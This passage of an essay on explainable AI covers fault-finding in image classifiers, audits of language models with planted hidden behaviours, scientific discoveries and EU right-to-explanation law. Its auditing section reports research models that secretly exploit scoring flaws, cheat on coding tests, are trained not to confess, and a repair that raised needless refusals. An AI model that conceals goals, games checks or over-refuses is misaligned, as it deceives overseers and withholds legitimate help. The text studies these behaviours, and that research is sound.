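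Nobody had suspected the source tag on the horse pictures, but it appeared on about a fifth of them, so an engineer who looks at heatmaps for 20 random horse pictures has only about a 1% chance of seeing none with a tag. If the tag had been on one picture in a hundred, the chance of missing it would be 82%. By contrast, Adebayo and colleagues deliberately tested pictures without the misleading feature, so the heatmaps could not highlight it. Heatmaps can therefore reveal an unsuspected fault if the feature is visible and common in the pictures that someone inspects, and if that person recognises it as wrong. The program that groups heatmaps improves the chance of finding a fault by covering the whole dataset, but it can't help with a feature that the dataset doesn't contain.

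Explanations are more dependable for confirming a suspected fault. But an engineer who already suspects a fault can also test for it by editing the pictures and checking how the output changes, which is how the researchers established which models were faulty.

### From diagnosis to repair

Suppose an engineer wants to stop a classifier from relying on the source tag. In this invented example, 400 of 10,000 pictures show horses, and the tag appears on 80 of those 400 and on no other pictures. The engineer could crop the tag out of the 80 pictures, or paste it onto a fifth of the 9,600 pictures without horses. Pasting would leave 2,000 tagged pictures, of which 80, or 4%, show horses. Horses also make up 4% of the whole collection, so the tag would no longer help predict whether a picture shows a horse. Neither repair requires an explanation once somebody knows about the tag.

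Changing the model can require more knowledge of how it works. Kauffmann and colleagues found that CLIP, a general image model related to PubMedCLIP, treated two pictures of garbage trucks as similar because both had a logo in the corner. When the team added a logo to every picture, the accuracy of a truck classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. To make CLIP rely less on logos, they removed the parts of an early layer that responded most strongly to text. Repairing the shared model lets engineers leave the classifiers built on it unchanged, but it could harm any classifier that needs to read text, such as one that recognises road signs.

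Engineers can also train a network with a penalty for heatmaps that put relevance on the wrong pixels. This is convenient, but training may change the heatmap while the model goes on using the same feature. Engineers therefore need to test the repair on edited pictures, just as they tested the diagnosis.

Some repairs don't need a diagnosis. The 2020 study of anomaly detection found that each model relied on wrong features in its own way, and that combining several models reduced the problem and improved the results. In the pneumonia team's readable models, by contrast, the explanation was also the part to be repaired, so an expert could redraw the asthma term. An engineer who knows that a tag matters to a neural network still doesn't know which of its millions of weights to change.

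### Looking for hidden behaviour in language models

Engineers have to search more widely for faults in language models, because a fault may be a tendency that appears only in certain conversations, such as flattering a particular group of users. They also have no image on which to draw a heatmap. Researchers therefore test auditing methods by planting a tendency in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it.

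In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal this. Three of four teams discovered the hidden objective. Those three could examine the model's internal activity and its training data, while the fourth could only converse with it. The result doesn't show how much explanation helped, because the successful teams could also search the training data, which doesn't require understanding the model.

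Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared the tools more carefully in a later benchmark, *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours in a language model, including secret loyalty to Russia's interests, inventing citations, and scepticism about AI regulation. They used two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess, which gave 56 models. The auditor, another AI model called Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and it succeeded if any of them was right.

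| What the auditor could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus continuations of many varied texts | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus simulated messages from the model's users | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus answers whose opening words the auditor's tool supplied | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus answers after pushing internal activity towards "honesty" | 22.3% |

The three best tools used only the model's behaviour. In each, a helper model wrote a wide range of prompts and returned the results to the auditor. Tools that read or changed the model's internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models. On models trained more strongly not to confess, the auditor did slightly worse with them than with chat alone. Pushing models towards honesty did harm because they confessed to faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted effort on false leads.

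Internal tools sometimes helped the auditor find what it missed with chat alone. On one of the easier models, the auditor discovered the scepticism about AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks internal activity down into features that people can often name. Some of these features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, which gave the auditor a subject to ask about. But two of the tools that used only behaviour succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on the same model.

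In other cases, the auditor had the evidence but failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing in the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues found the same problem with evidence from behaviour, so it isn't limited to explanations. It resembles the case of the people who saw heatmaps of backgrounds and still weren't sure whether to reject the model. A more capable auditor might do better with the same tools. But planting a behaviour through narrow training can leave unusually clear traces inside a model, so these results may overstate how well the internal tools work.

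Whether explanations help engineers find faults may depend largely on how much a model's written reasoning reveals. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of medical language models with planted biases. Auditors who saw only the model's behaviour were more successful when its written reasoning openly used the bias (correlation 0.79). Tools that examine a model's internals would be most valuable for biases that never appear in the text, but this result doesn't show that such tools can find them.

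### Repairs that skip the explanation

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to repair small language models without knowing why the models misbehaved. The agents worked on ten known failures, including deception, inventing facts and sycophancy, here meaning giving in to a user's false belief. For each failure, the agents received a definition, the names of three to five benchmarks and the model's current scores. They read the research literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one processor, checked the new scores and started again.

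The agents proposed 1,601 methods. For each of the ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The agents' methods beat proposals from 28 experienced researchers on the seven failures the researchers had worked on, though the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results.

The benchmarks defined each fault and measured its repair, so the agents didn't have to explain why a model failed. Most methods trained the model on examples of better behaviour or on comparisons between better and worse answers. About 24% of the methods used steering, which changes the model's internal activity. For example, an engineer can compare a model's activity when it flatters a user with its activity when it doesn't, then push the activity away from the flattering direction. The best method for sycophancy used steering to produce a less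 sycophantic version of the model, then trained the model to imitate that version. It closed 26.4% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. The best result without steering or several other techniques was 18.7%, but each figure comes from a single run.

Engineers can steer a model without knowing why it flatters people, though they need access to its internals. Similarly, they can remove the parts of CLIP that respond to text without understanding how CLIP reads. Research that tries to explain models has still contributed to such repairs. For jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful, many of the agents' methods edited an internal direction that earlier researchers had identified while studying how models refuse requests.

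A repair guided only by test scores can itself become a case of Clever Hans. When Chen and colleagues let the agents optimise a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in a document, the best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, the negative figure meaning that the model got worse. In a separate experiment on a larger model, one method achieved the highest safety score partly by making the model refuse more harmless requests. The researchers found both problems through further behavioural tests, and dealt with them by using several benchmarks at once and rejecting methods that increased needless refusals.

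This is strong evidence that engineers can reduce some known faults without explaining them, at least in small models and as far as the benchmarks can measure. This approach doesn't help with faults nobody has noticed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. They suggest building a tool that could turn a few transcripts of a new failure into a test, but someone would have to find those transcripts first.

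## Can scientists learn something new by explaining a model?

When a model relies on an unexpected pattern, an engineer will usually want to know whether to remove it, while a scientist may be more interested in whether it is a real pattern that nobody had noticed. Samek and colleagues thought that only explainable models were useful to scientists, because scientists also look for laws of nature. Samek and Müller add that the need to interpret results long led scientists to prefer linear models, although such models also need less data and computing power.

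A model can lead scientists to a law without anyone explaining the model, so the conclusion wouldn't follow even if scientists wanted only laws. Suppose a neural network predicts which chemicals kill a certain bacterium. Chemists could test the chemicals with the highest scores and learn from the results without knowing how the network produced the scores. They could also find out which part of a molecule raised its score, guess that this part kills the bacterium, and test other molecules that contain it. The explanation would then give them a hypothesis, which they would still have to test by experiment. More ambitiously, they could try to extract a rule or concept that the network had learned and no chemist knew, and then use it without the network. The 2017 claim holds only if the predictions are useless on their own, and in some cases they clearly aren't.

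### A theorem about knots

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space, and two knots are equivalent if one can be deformed into the other without cutting it. Mathematicians tell knots apart with invariants, quantities that are the same for equivalent knots. Some invariants come from algebra and others from the geometry of the space around the knot. Before 2021, mathematicians knew of almost no connections between the two kinds.

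In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to predict a knot's signature, an algebraic invariant that is a whole number, from about a dozen geometric measurements of the knot. It was right for 78% of new knots, against a baseline of 25%. The signature is easy to calculate directly, so the predictions themselves had almost no value, but their accuracy suggested that the geometry and the signature were connected, and the mathematicians wanted to know how.

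They gave each measurement an attribution score:

rᵢ = average over all knots of |∂L / ∂xᵢ|

Here xᵢ is one of the measurements and L is the network's loss, a measure of how wrong its prediction is. This method is close to the sensitivity analysis that highlighted the flowers in front of the rooster, but it averages over a whole dataset, so it gives a global explanation. Three measurements stood out. To check the result, the team trained a new network on those three alone, and it was as accurate as the original.

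All three describe the same object. The space around the knot ends in a surface shaped like the skin of a doughnut, which mathematicians can cut open and lay flat as a parallelogram. One side, λ, runs along the knot, and the other, μ, goes once around it. μ is a complex number, so it counts as two measurements. The mathematicians combined them into a new quantity, the natural slope, which measures how far the parallelogram is from having right angles:

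slope = Re(λ/μ) = λ × Re(μ) / |μ|²

A straight-line model that used only the slope again reached 78%. The slope is close to twice the signature, and *The Signature and Cusp Geometry of Hyperbolic Knots* (Davies, Juhász and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two examples.

| Knot | λ | μ | Slope | Twice the signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stevedore knot | 3.93 | 0.72 + 1.02i | 1.8 | 0 |
| 12a52 | 27.72 | −1.28 + 0.51i | −18.6 | −16 |

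The team first conjectured that the gap between a knot's slope and twice its signature was at most a constant times the knot's volume (the volume of the space around it), plus another constant. Several large datasets supported this, but the mathematicians found counterexamples by building about 36,000 knots of a special kind. The conjecture fails, for example, when three strands of a knot that run in the same direction are given q full twists. For large q, the slope changes by about −9q and twice the signature by about −8q, so the gap grows by about q. The volume stays below a fixed limit, so with enough twists the gap exceeds any bound that depends only on volume.

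The theorem they finally proved has an extra term:

|2 × signature − slope| ≤ c × volume / (injectivity radius)³

The injectivity radius is small when the space around the knot contains a very short loop, as it does after many twists. Attribution had ranked this radius among the next most important measurements, but only the counterexamples showed why the theorem needed it. An explanation of the network could describe only what predicted the signature in the training data, where knots with a very small injectivity radius are rare.

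*Illuminating new and known relations between knot invariants* (2022) calls the theorem perhaps the most impressive result so far from applying machine learning to knots. In *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (2021), Davis thinks people have overstated the network's part in it. The mathematicians chose the measurements, built the datasets, invented the slope, found the counterexamples and wrote the proof. The network only showed that three measurements predicted the signature well. Davis argues that ordinary statistics would probably have done the same with a dozen inputs and nearly three million examples.

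He may be too optimistic about the simplest methods. A knot's mirror image has the opposite signature and the opposite Re(μ) but the same λ, so a linear regression on equal numbers of knots and mirror images would give λ no weight. A method that allows inputs to interact could still have found the connection without a neural network. That is an objection to using deep learning, but the mathematicians would have needed an explanation of which measurements any model relied on, because they had no use for its predictions.

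Davis is more impressed by another result in the same paper, about symmetric groups, which describe the ways of rearranging a set of objects. A network predicted the coefficients of certain polynomials from graphs with up to 362,880 points, too large to study by eye. Attribution showed that edges of one kind mattered more than the mathematicians had expected, although nobody had given the network the edge labels. The mathematicians used this finding to prove a formula for the polynomials. They also conjectured a more general version, which they checked on about three million graphs but could not yet prove.

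### A class of antibiotics

Chemists can't prove that a drug works, so they have to test it. *'Explainable' AI identifies a new class of antibiotics* (Wong and Collins, 2023) summarises their team's search for drugs against *Staphylococcus aureus*, a bacterium that causes abscesses and sepsis and often resists existing antibiotics. The team measured whether 39,312 compounds stopped the bacterium from growing, and whether they killed three kinds of human cell. It used the results to train graph neural networks, which treat a molecule as atoms joined by bonds, and then used the networks to predict the effects of 12,076,365 compounds. Of these, 3,646, or about one in 3,300, seemed effective, harmless to human cells, chemically novel and suitable as drugs.

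To explain a high score, a program removed atoms and bonds from the molecule a few at a time and had the network score what remained. If a fragment accounted for much of the score by itself, the team called it the rationale for the prediction. They computed rationales for 380 compounds, ran laboratory tests, and then focused on a fragment that two promising compounds shared. Both compounds worked against MRSA, a form of the bacterium that resists many antibiotics. One also reduced MRSA infections in two kinds of mouse experiments.

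It's hard to say how much the explanations contributed. The networks had already given both compounds high scores, so the chemists might have found them by testing the top predictions. The same laboratory had used graph neural networks to discover halicin, another compound that stops bacteria from growing, before it developed its method for explaining predictions. Wong and Collins report that their approach substantially increased the rate of true discoveries. Lynn Silver, an outside expert whose comment appears with their summary, thinks it may well improve the odds compared with random screening. The same networks without the explanations would be a harder and more informative comparison than random screening, which is easy to beat.

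Unlike a list of scores, the explanations identified a fragment that the two compounds share. This suggests that the compounds belong to one structural class, so chemists can look for other members or change the rest of the molecule to make a better drug. The fragment doesn't show why the compounds kill bacteria, because the networks had no data on how drugs act. Further laboratory work showed that the compounds disrupt the difference in acidity across the bacterial membrane.

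A molecule that works in mice may also never become a medicine. According to Abduljalil, Ataide and Kwan (2026), in *Antibacterial Drug Discovery*, about 90% of candidate molecules in traditional drug development fail before human trials or in their first phase. They fail because they are toxic or don't work well enough, and researchers can't determine either in advance from the score or the rationale.

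### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

The theorem and the antibiotics began with explanations that pointed to inputs, such as a side of a parallelogram or a piece of a molecule. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract whole concepts from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and plays far better than any human.

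AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations. For a given position, the researchers compared the line of play it preferred with lines it had rejected, and recorded the network's internal activity at each step. They then looked for a list of weights, v, that satisfied

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the activity in the preferred line and z⁻ the activity in a rejected one. A v that meets this condition measures something the preferred line has more of. (When a plan works by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed.) Many lists satisfy the condition, so the researchers took the one with the smallest total of absolute weights, which usually has few weights other than zero. They tested the method on strategic themes that chess players already have names for. When they pushed AlphaZero's internal activity towards such a theme, it solved more puzzles on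 that theme, so the weights captured something that affects its play.

The researchers discarded most of the candidate concepts. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated each concept, and dropped any concept it couldn't learn to apply, which removed 97.6% of them. They also dropped concepts that they could express just as well using patterns from human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest. Together, the two steps would leave about 17 of every 1,000 candidates.

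Four grandmasters then solved puzzles based on some of the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. These counts follow from the published percentages and the number of puzzles each player saw:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
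| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 52 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened the enemy king's defence, making a queen sacrifice possible several moves later. After seeing the idea, the grandmaster called it clever. The grandmaster's score on puzzles for this concept rose from zero out of four to two out of four.

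These results are encouraging but don't establish much. The fourth player improved by only one puzzle, and the new puzzles may have been easier. "Correct" means that the player chose AlphaZero's move, so the study doesn't show that anyone won more games afterward. It also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's play in positions unrelated to the concepts. Schut and colleagues made that comparison with the student network, which learned much more from the chosen positions than from random ones, but a network may not learn the way a grandmaster does.

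The players also did not receive an explanation in the usual sense. They saw positions and AlphaZero's calculations, but never the list of weights or a statement of the concept. The researchers could describe a concept only loosely, by its relation to familiar ideas such as controlling space. The grandmasters learned from examples, much as professionals learned from move 37 by watching the rest of the game. The analysis of AlphaZero's internal activity added a way to choose the examples.

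### AlphaFold, which explained nothing

AlphaFold, another DeepMind system, is the strongest evidence that a model can be useful in science without being explainable. It predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its amino acid sequence. Finding a single shape in the laboratory can take months or years. In 2022 DeepMind released predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins, and in 2024 Demis Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. Biologists use the shapes to plan experiments and interpret measurements without knowing how the network arrived at them. AlphaFold estimates how reliable each part of a prediction is, but the estimate doesn't explain why the network predicted that shape.

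One could defend the 2017 claim by saying that Samek and colleagues were talking about laws, while a shape is a fact about one protein. AlphaFold predicts the finished shape but doesn't describe how the chain of amino acids folds into it, so someone who studies folding would have a good reason to look inside the network. That's a fair defense, but it doesn't show that only explainable models are useful to science. Much of science consists of collecting reliable facts, and a system that supplies them by the million is useful even if it contains no law that anyone can read.

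Mathematicians could already calculate knot signatures, so all they could gain from the network that predicted them was an explanation. Biologists gained a great deal from AlphaFold's predictions alone, because they had no quick way to find the shapes of most proteins. Whether scientists need an explanation seems to depend on whether they could easily have found the answer another way.

### An explanation of the model or of the world?

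Even a faithful explanation describes only the model, which may have learned an artefact of the data. For example, laboratories often measure bacterial growth by shining light through a dish, because growing bacteria make the liquid cloudy. Strongly coloured compounds also block light, so the instrument might record growth in dishes where the bacteria had died. A network trained on these records would learn that the part of the molecule that gives it colour predicts that a compound will not kill bacteria. An explanation could correctly identify this pattern, and a chemist might wrongly conclude that this part protects bacteria.

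The philosopher Emily Sullivan argued in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that the main obstacle to learning from a model is weak evidence connecting it to the world, which she calls "link uncertainty", rather than the model's opacity. Dermatologists have a great deal of evidence that a mole's appearance is related to skin cancer, so a network that classifies photographs of moles can add to their understanding even if nobody can follow its calculations. Sullivan contrasts this with a network built to infer people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. There was little evidence that the shape of a face is related to sexual orientation, and the network could have been picking up on grooming or the way people photograph themselves. A complete explanation of its calculations would not provide evidence that the relationship exists.

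Sullivan's argument makes it difficult to claim that explanation is enough for science, but it is a weaker objection to the claim that explanation helps. Researchers need to know which link between model and world to investigate before they can collect evidence for it, and an explanation can help them identify that link. In the network that judged faces, an attribution method might have highlighted hairstyles or glasses, and researchers could then have changed these in the photographs and checked whether the output changed. With the coloured compounds, a chemist who saw which part of the molecule mattered might recognise it as a dye and repeat the measurement in another way.

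Evo 2 is a large model trained on DNA from all the main branches of life. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2025), Brixi and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find features in its internal activity. Some features matched the boundaries between the parts of a gene that code for protein and the parts that don't, and another marked viral DNA inside bacterial genomes. None of this was labelled in the training data. Biologists had already established it by other means, which is good evidence that the features correspond to something real, but also means that biologists learned nothing new about genomes from them. A feature that matches nothing biologists already know could be a discovery or an artefact, and it would take a laboratory test to find out which.

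### Proofs from a black box

In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023), the philosopher Eamon Duede distinguishes how scientists arrive at an idea from how they justify it. He argues that a network's opacity doesn't undermine a result if the network only suggests where to look and scientists then establish the result independently. The knot theorem fits this case well. Its proof doesn't rely on a neural network, so it would be just as valid if the attribution scores had been wrong.

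The argument is persuasive about justification, but explanation can still help discovery, since the attribution scores led the mathematicians to the right three measurements. The argument also applies only when scientists can check the model's output independently. A biologist who uses a predicted protein shape that nobody has measured is relying on AlphaFold's record with other proteins. If a model forecasts the climate of 2100, nobody can compare the forecast with the outcome in time to act on it. In both cases the model's output is part of the justification, so the questions about verifying a black box apply again.

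The check can be most complete in mathematics. In August 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with solutions found by an internal version of its Astra model. The problems ranged from high-dimensional geometry to cryptography, and each had been open for at least ten years, according to Quartz (2026). People used the same model to turn the arguments into 249 pages of manuscripts. The model then translated each argument into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Lean users can write "sorry" in place of a step they haven't proved, and Quartz reports that the published files contain no such placeholders.

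A black box wrote both the proof and the translation, but this doesn't affect the check. The part of Lean that accepts or rejects a proof is a fairly small program that people have examined, and it applies the same rules whoever the author is. Willison (2026) points out that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems the model had failed to solve. Without that number, it is hard to judge how good the model is at mathematics, but the omission doesn't weaken a proof that passes the check.

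Proofs in ordinary mathematical language are harder to trust. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes First Proof, a February 2026 challenge that gave entrants a week to answer ten research-level questions with their AI models. OpenAI attempted all ten and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. The experts don't need to explain the model either, because they can read the proof itself. But they can miss an error, especially in a long, fluently written proof.

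Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what mathematicians intended. This resembles the problem of stating the right property in formal verification. If the translation of a problem into Lean leaves out a difficult case, a correct proof may settle an easier question. Mathematicians therefore have to read the definitions and the statement of each theorem, although they can leave checking the proof's steps to the computer.

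Mathematicians may want to read those steps anyway, because they value a proof partly for showing why a theorem is true and for methods they can use elsewhere. A computer-checked proof that nobody can follow gives them certainty but little of this understanding. They would need an explanation of the proof itself, and an account of how Astra came to write it might not help them.

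## What explanation does EU law entitle a person to?

A mathematician can check a proof without knowing how a model found it, but someone refused a loan can't check the decision that way, because the lender has the model and often a commercial reason to keep it secret. Samek and colleagues wrote in 2017 that new European Union rules, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gave this person a "right to explanation". EU lawmakers adopted the GDPR in 2016, and it has applied since May 2018. Lawyers disagreed about whether it contained such a right until the EU's highest court confirmed in 2025 that it does. But the right covers only some decisions, and lawmakers have added two other rights with different limits.

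### What the GDPR provides

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that relies solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article doesn't mention AI, so the lender's short formula counts as automated processing just as a neural network does.

An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision, but these minimum safeguards don't include an explanation.

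Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR set out what an organisation must tell a person about its use of their data. Article 13 applies when the organisation collects the data from the person, and Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere. Article 15 lets the person ask for information later. All three use the same words to require an organisation that makes automated decisions of the kind covered by Article 22 to disclose this and provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and expected consequences for the person.

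The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, which repeats the three safeguards from Article 22 and adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision". Recitals are numbered paragraphs before the articles, in which lawmakers give their reasons. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but a recital can't create a duty by itself.

### Three readings of the same words

Goodman and Flaxman argued in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (2016) that the GDPR would in effect create a right to explanation. They thought that meaningful information about a model's logic had to include at least some account of how its inputs relate to its predictions.

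Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in 2017 with *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation*. They distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining one decision, which is roughly the difference between a global and a local explanation. In their view, the GDPR required only the general kind. The European Parliament had proposed putting the explanation of a decision in a binding article, but the final text left it in a recital. They also pointed out that organisations give the notices required by Articles 13 and 14 before making any decision, so those notices can only describe the system. Article 15 uses the same wording.

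Selbst and Powles answered later that year in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, arguing that information is meaningful only if it helps people exercise their rights, such as the right to contest a decision. They also doubted that explaining the system can be separated from explaining the decision. A loan applicant who knows the lender's formula and her own figures can work out that she scored 0.9 and needed 1.0, so a full description of the system also explains her refusal.

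That last argument works well for a short formula, but for a neural network it holds only in principle, because no applicant could do the calculation. A general description short enough for her to read ("we consider your income and payment history") would not tell her why the lender refused her. The drafting history is a good argument for the other side, since lawmakers who left a right out of the binding text probably did not mean to include it there in different words. But they kept it in a recital, where judges could use it to interpret the articles.

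### When a credit score is the decision

The duty to provide information about a decision's logic mainly concerns decisions covered by Article 22, so companies could try to avoid it by dividing the work between them. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely people are to repay their debts and gives the scores to lenders. One lender refused a loan to a woman identified only as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its methods, but would not reveal which factors it used or how it weighted them because it considered these trade secrets. It added that its clients made the decisions.

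OQ's case reached a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether calculating the score was itself a decision under Article 22. The CJEU interprets EU law when national courts ask it to, and the national court then decides the case. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU considered three conditions for Article 22 to apply. There must be a decision, it must rely solely on automated processing, and it must significantly affect the person. The CJEU read "decision" broadly enough to include a credit score. SCHUFA calculated the score automatically, and according to the Wiesbaden court, banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is low. The score is therefore a decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

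The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand information from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made one. She could demand it from the bank, but a bank generally doesn't know how the agency calculated the score.

The court didn't specify how strongly a lender has to rely on the score. Suppose staff at two banks review every application, but staff at the first reject 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score and staff at the second reject 60. The first bank clearly draws strongly on the score, even though a person signs each refusal, but the second is harder to classify. The same score from the same agency could therefore count as a decision at one bank and not at the other. An applicant may not know whether she has a right to an explanation until she learns how her bank uses the score.

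The CJEU treats Article 22 as a ban with exceptions, so if the score is a decision, the agency needs an exception. The Wiesbaden court thought that only a German law on scoring could provide one, and it seriously doubted that this law was compatible with the GDPR. If the law is incompatible, SCHUFA's scoring is unlawful even if SCHUFA explains it well.

The judges said little about explanations in 2023. They drew on recital 71 to list the safeguards that a national law authorising automated decisions must contain, and named the rights to obtain human intervention, to express one's point of view and to challenge the decision. They left out the right to an explanation, which appears in the same sentence of the recital.

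### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The explanation was the main issue in an Austrian case. A mobile phone operator refused a woman identified as CK a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved in the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that it had told her enough and that the rest was a trade secret.

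The agency lost in 2019. It had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and the court found that this didn't let her understand how it had arrived at her score. The agency provided nothing more, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that it had met its obligation, so CK sued again.

The Vienna court that heard CK's second case asked an expert what the agency had to disclose. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule during the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check all this.

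The court had good reason to want the agency's explanation checked. The information CK received suggested that her credit standing was very good, but the assessment that led to the refusal of her contract treated her as unable to pay ten euros a month. The agency seemed to have explained a different calculation from the one that led to the refusal.

### What the Court of Justice decided

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU first considered the word "meaningful". Some language versions of the GDPR use a word closer to "useful" or "relevant", others use one closer to "important", and the English and German words can also suggest that the information is easy to understand. The court treated these meanings as complementary, so the information has to satisfy all of them. It then considered Article 12, which requires organisations to communicate concisely and in plain language. It also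 considered the purpose of the right, since people can't properly contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it.

The judges concluded that Article 15 provides "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of the result it produced. They based this right on the article's binding words about "the logic involved" and used recital 71 as support, which is roughly what Selbst and Powles had proposed. Wachter and colleagues were right that the recital creates no duty by itself, but the Court rejected their conclusion that people were entitled only to a general description of the system.

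The organisation must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, so the law requires the explanation to be faithful. A plausible account of how credit agencies usually work wouldn't meet this requirement, and neither would an account of a calculation that played no part in the refusal. If the Vienna court confirms that the information CK received didn't match the real assessment, the agency has to explain the difference.

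The judges also held that an organisation cannot simply hand over its algorithm, because neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise or intelligible enough. The formula on the expert's list would not have been enough by itself, even though it was the item the agency most wanted to protect. But the judgment refers to a *complex* formula. The lender's formula has only three inputs, so a bank that printed it with a sentence of explanation might well comply.

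Using a complex model doesn't excuse an organisation from explaining its decisions. A bank that uses a neural network must give the applicant the same kind of explanation as a bank that uses a short formula. The Court did not prohibit black-box models, but an organisation that chooses one bears the risk of being unable to explain it.

### The hint about counterfactuals

Under the judgment, the Vienna court could, for example, find it sufficiently clear to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. This describes a counterfactual explanation, which Wachter and Mittelstadt had themselves recommended in 2017 with Chris Russell. The loan applicant could be told that an income of 42.5 would have been enough.

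This is only a suggestion. The judges wrote that the national court "could" find such information sufficient, and the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says that it could be appropriate. Other national courts may require more.

They would have a good reason. Suppose the applicant has always paid on time and the missed payment on her record is a mistake. The statement about her income is true, but it doesn't tell her that the lender counted a missed payment, so she doesn't know there is anything to dispute. She might spend a year trying to earn more when correcting the record would have got her the loan at once. The judgment also requires that people can understand which of their data the organisation used and, according to the press release, how it used them. An explanation that meets this standard would probably list income, missed payments and debt, and then give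 one or more counterfactuals. It is less clear whether existing methods can do this reliably for a complex model.

The applicant can use another part of Article 15 to obtain her data and check whether they are correct. The CJEU treats this right as separate from the right to an explanation. She may need both, because her file won't show which entries affected the decision, and an explanation may not reveal that an entry is wrong.

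### When the explanation contains a trade secret

Credit agencies have a commercial interest in keeping their formulas secret. Under the GDPR's recitals, access to data should not harm trade secrets, but organisations should not use this as a reason to withhold all information. Austrian law had given secrecy more protection, generally excluding access whenever it would compromise a business or trade secret.

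The CJEU held that a general exclusion like this is incompatible with the GDPR. If an organisation believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the material to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court, rather than the organisation, then weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see.

A counterfactual can reduce the conflict because it reveals only part of the formula. Suppose the lender tells the applicant that she would have succeeded with 2.5 more income or 5 less debt. If each change is just enough, she can infer that the formula gives income twice as much weight as debt. If many applicants shared such answers, they could reconstruct much of a simple formula.

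The procedure may also help with false explanations. CK couldn't tell from her own information whether the agency had described the real calculation. The Vienna court had asked whether she was entitled to enough information to find out, possibly including other people's scores. The CJEU did not give her everything on the expert's list, but a court with the formula and those scores can run the comparison for her. This protects the secret but leaves her dependent on a court or authority with the time and expertise to do it. Her case suggests that this can be slow, since more than five years passed between the first ruling in her favour and the CJEU's judgment, which sent the dispute back to Vienna.

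### Two newer rights

The main limit on the GDPR right is the word "solely" in Article 22. If a bank employee considers the score along with other evidence and sometimes overrules it, the applicant may have no right to an explanation, even if the score strongly influenced the decision. Two newer EU laws cover such decisions.

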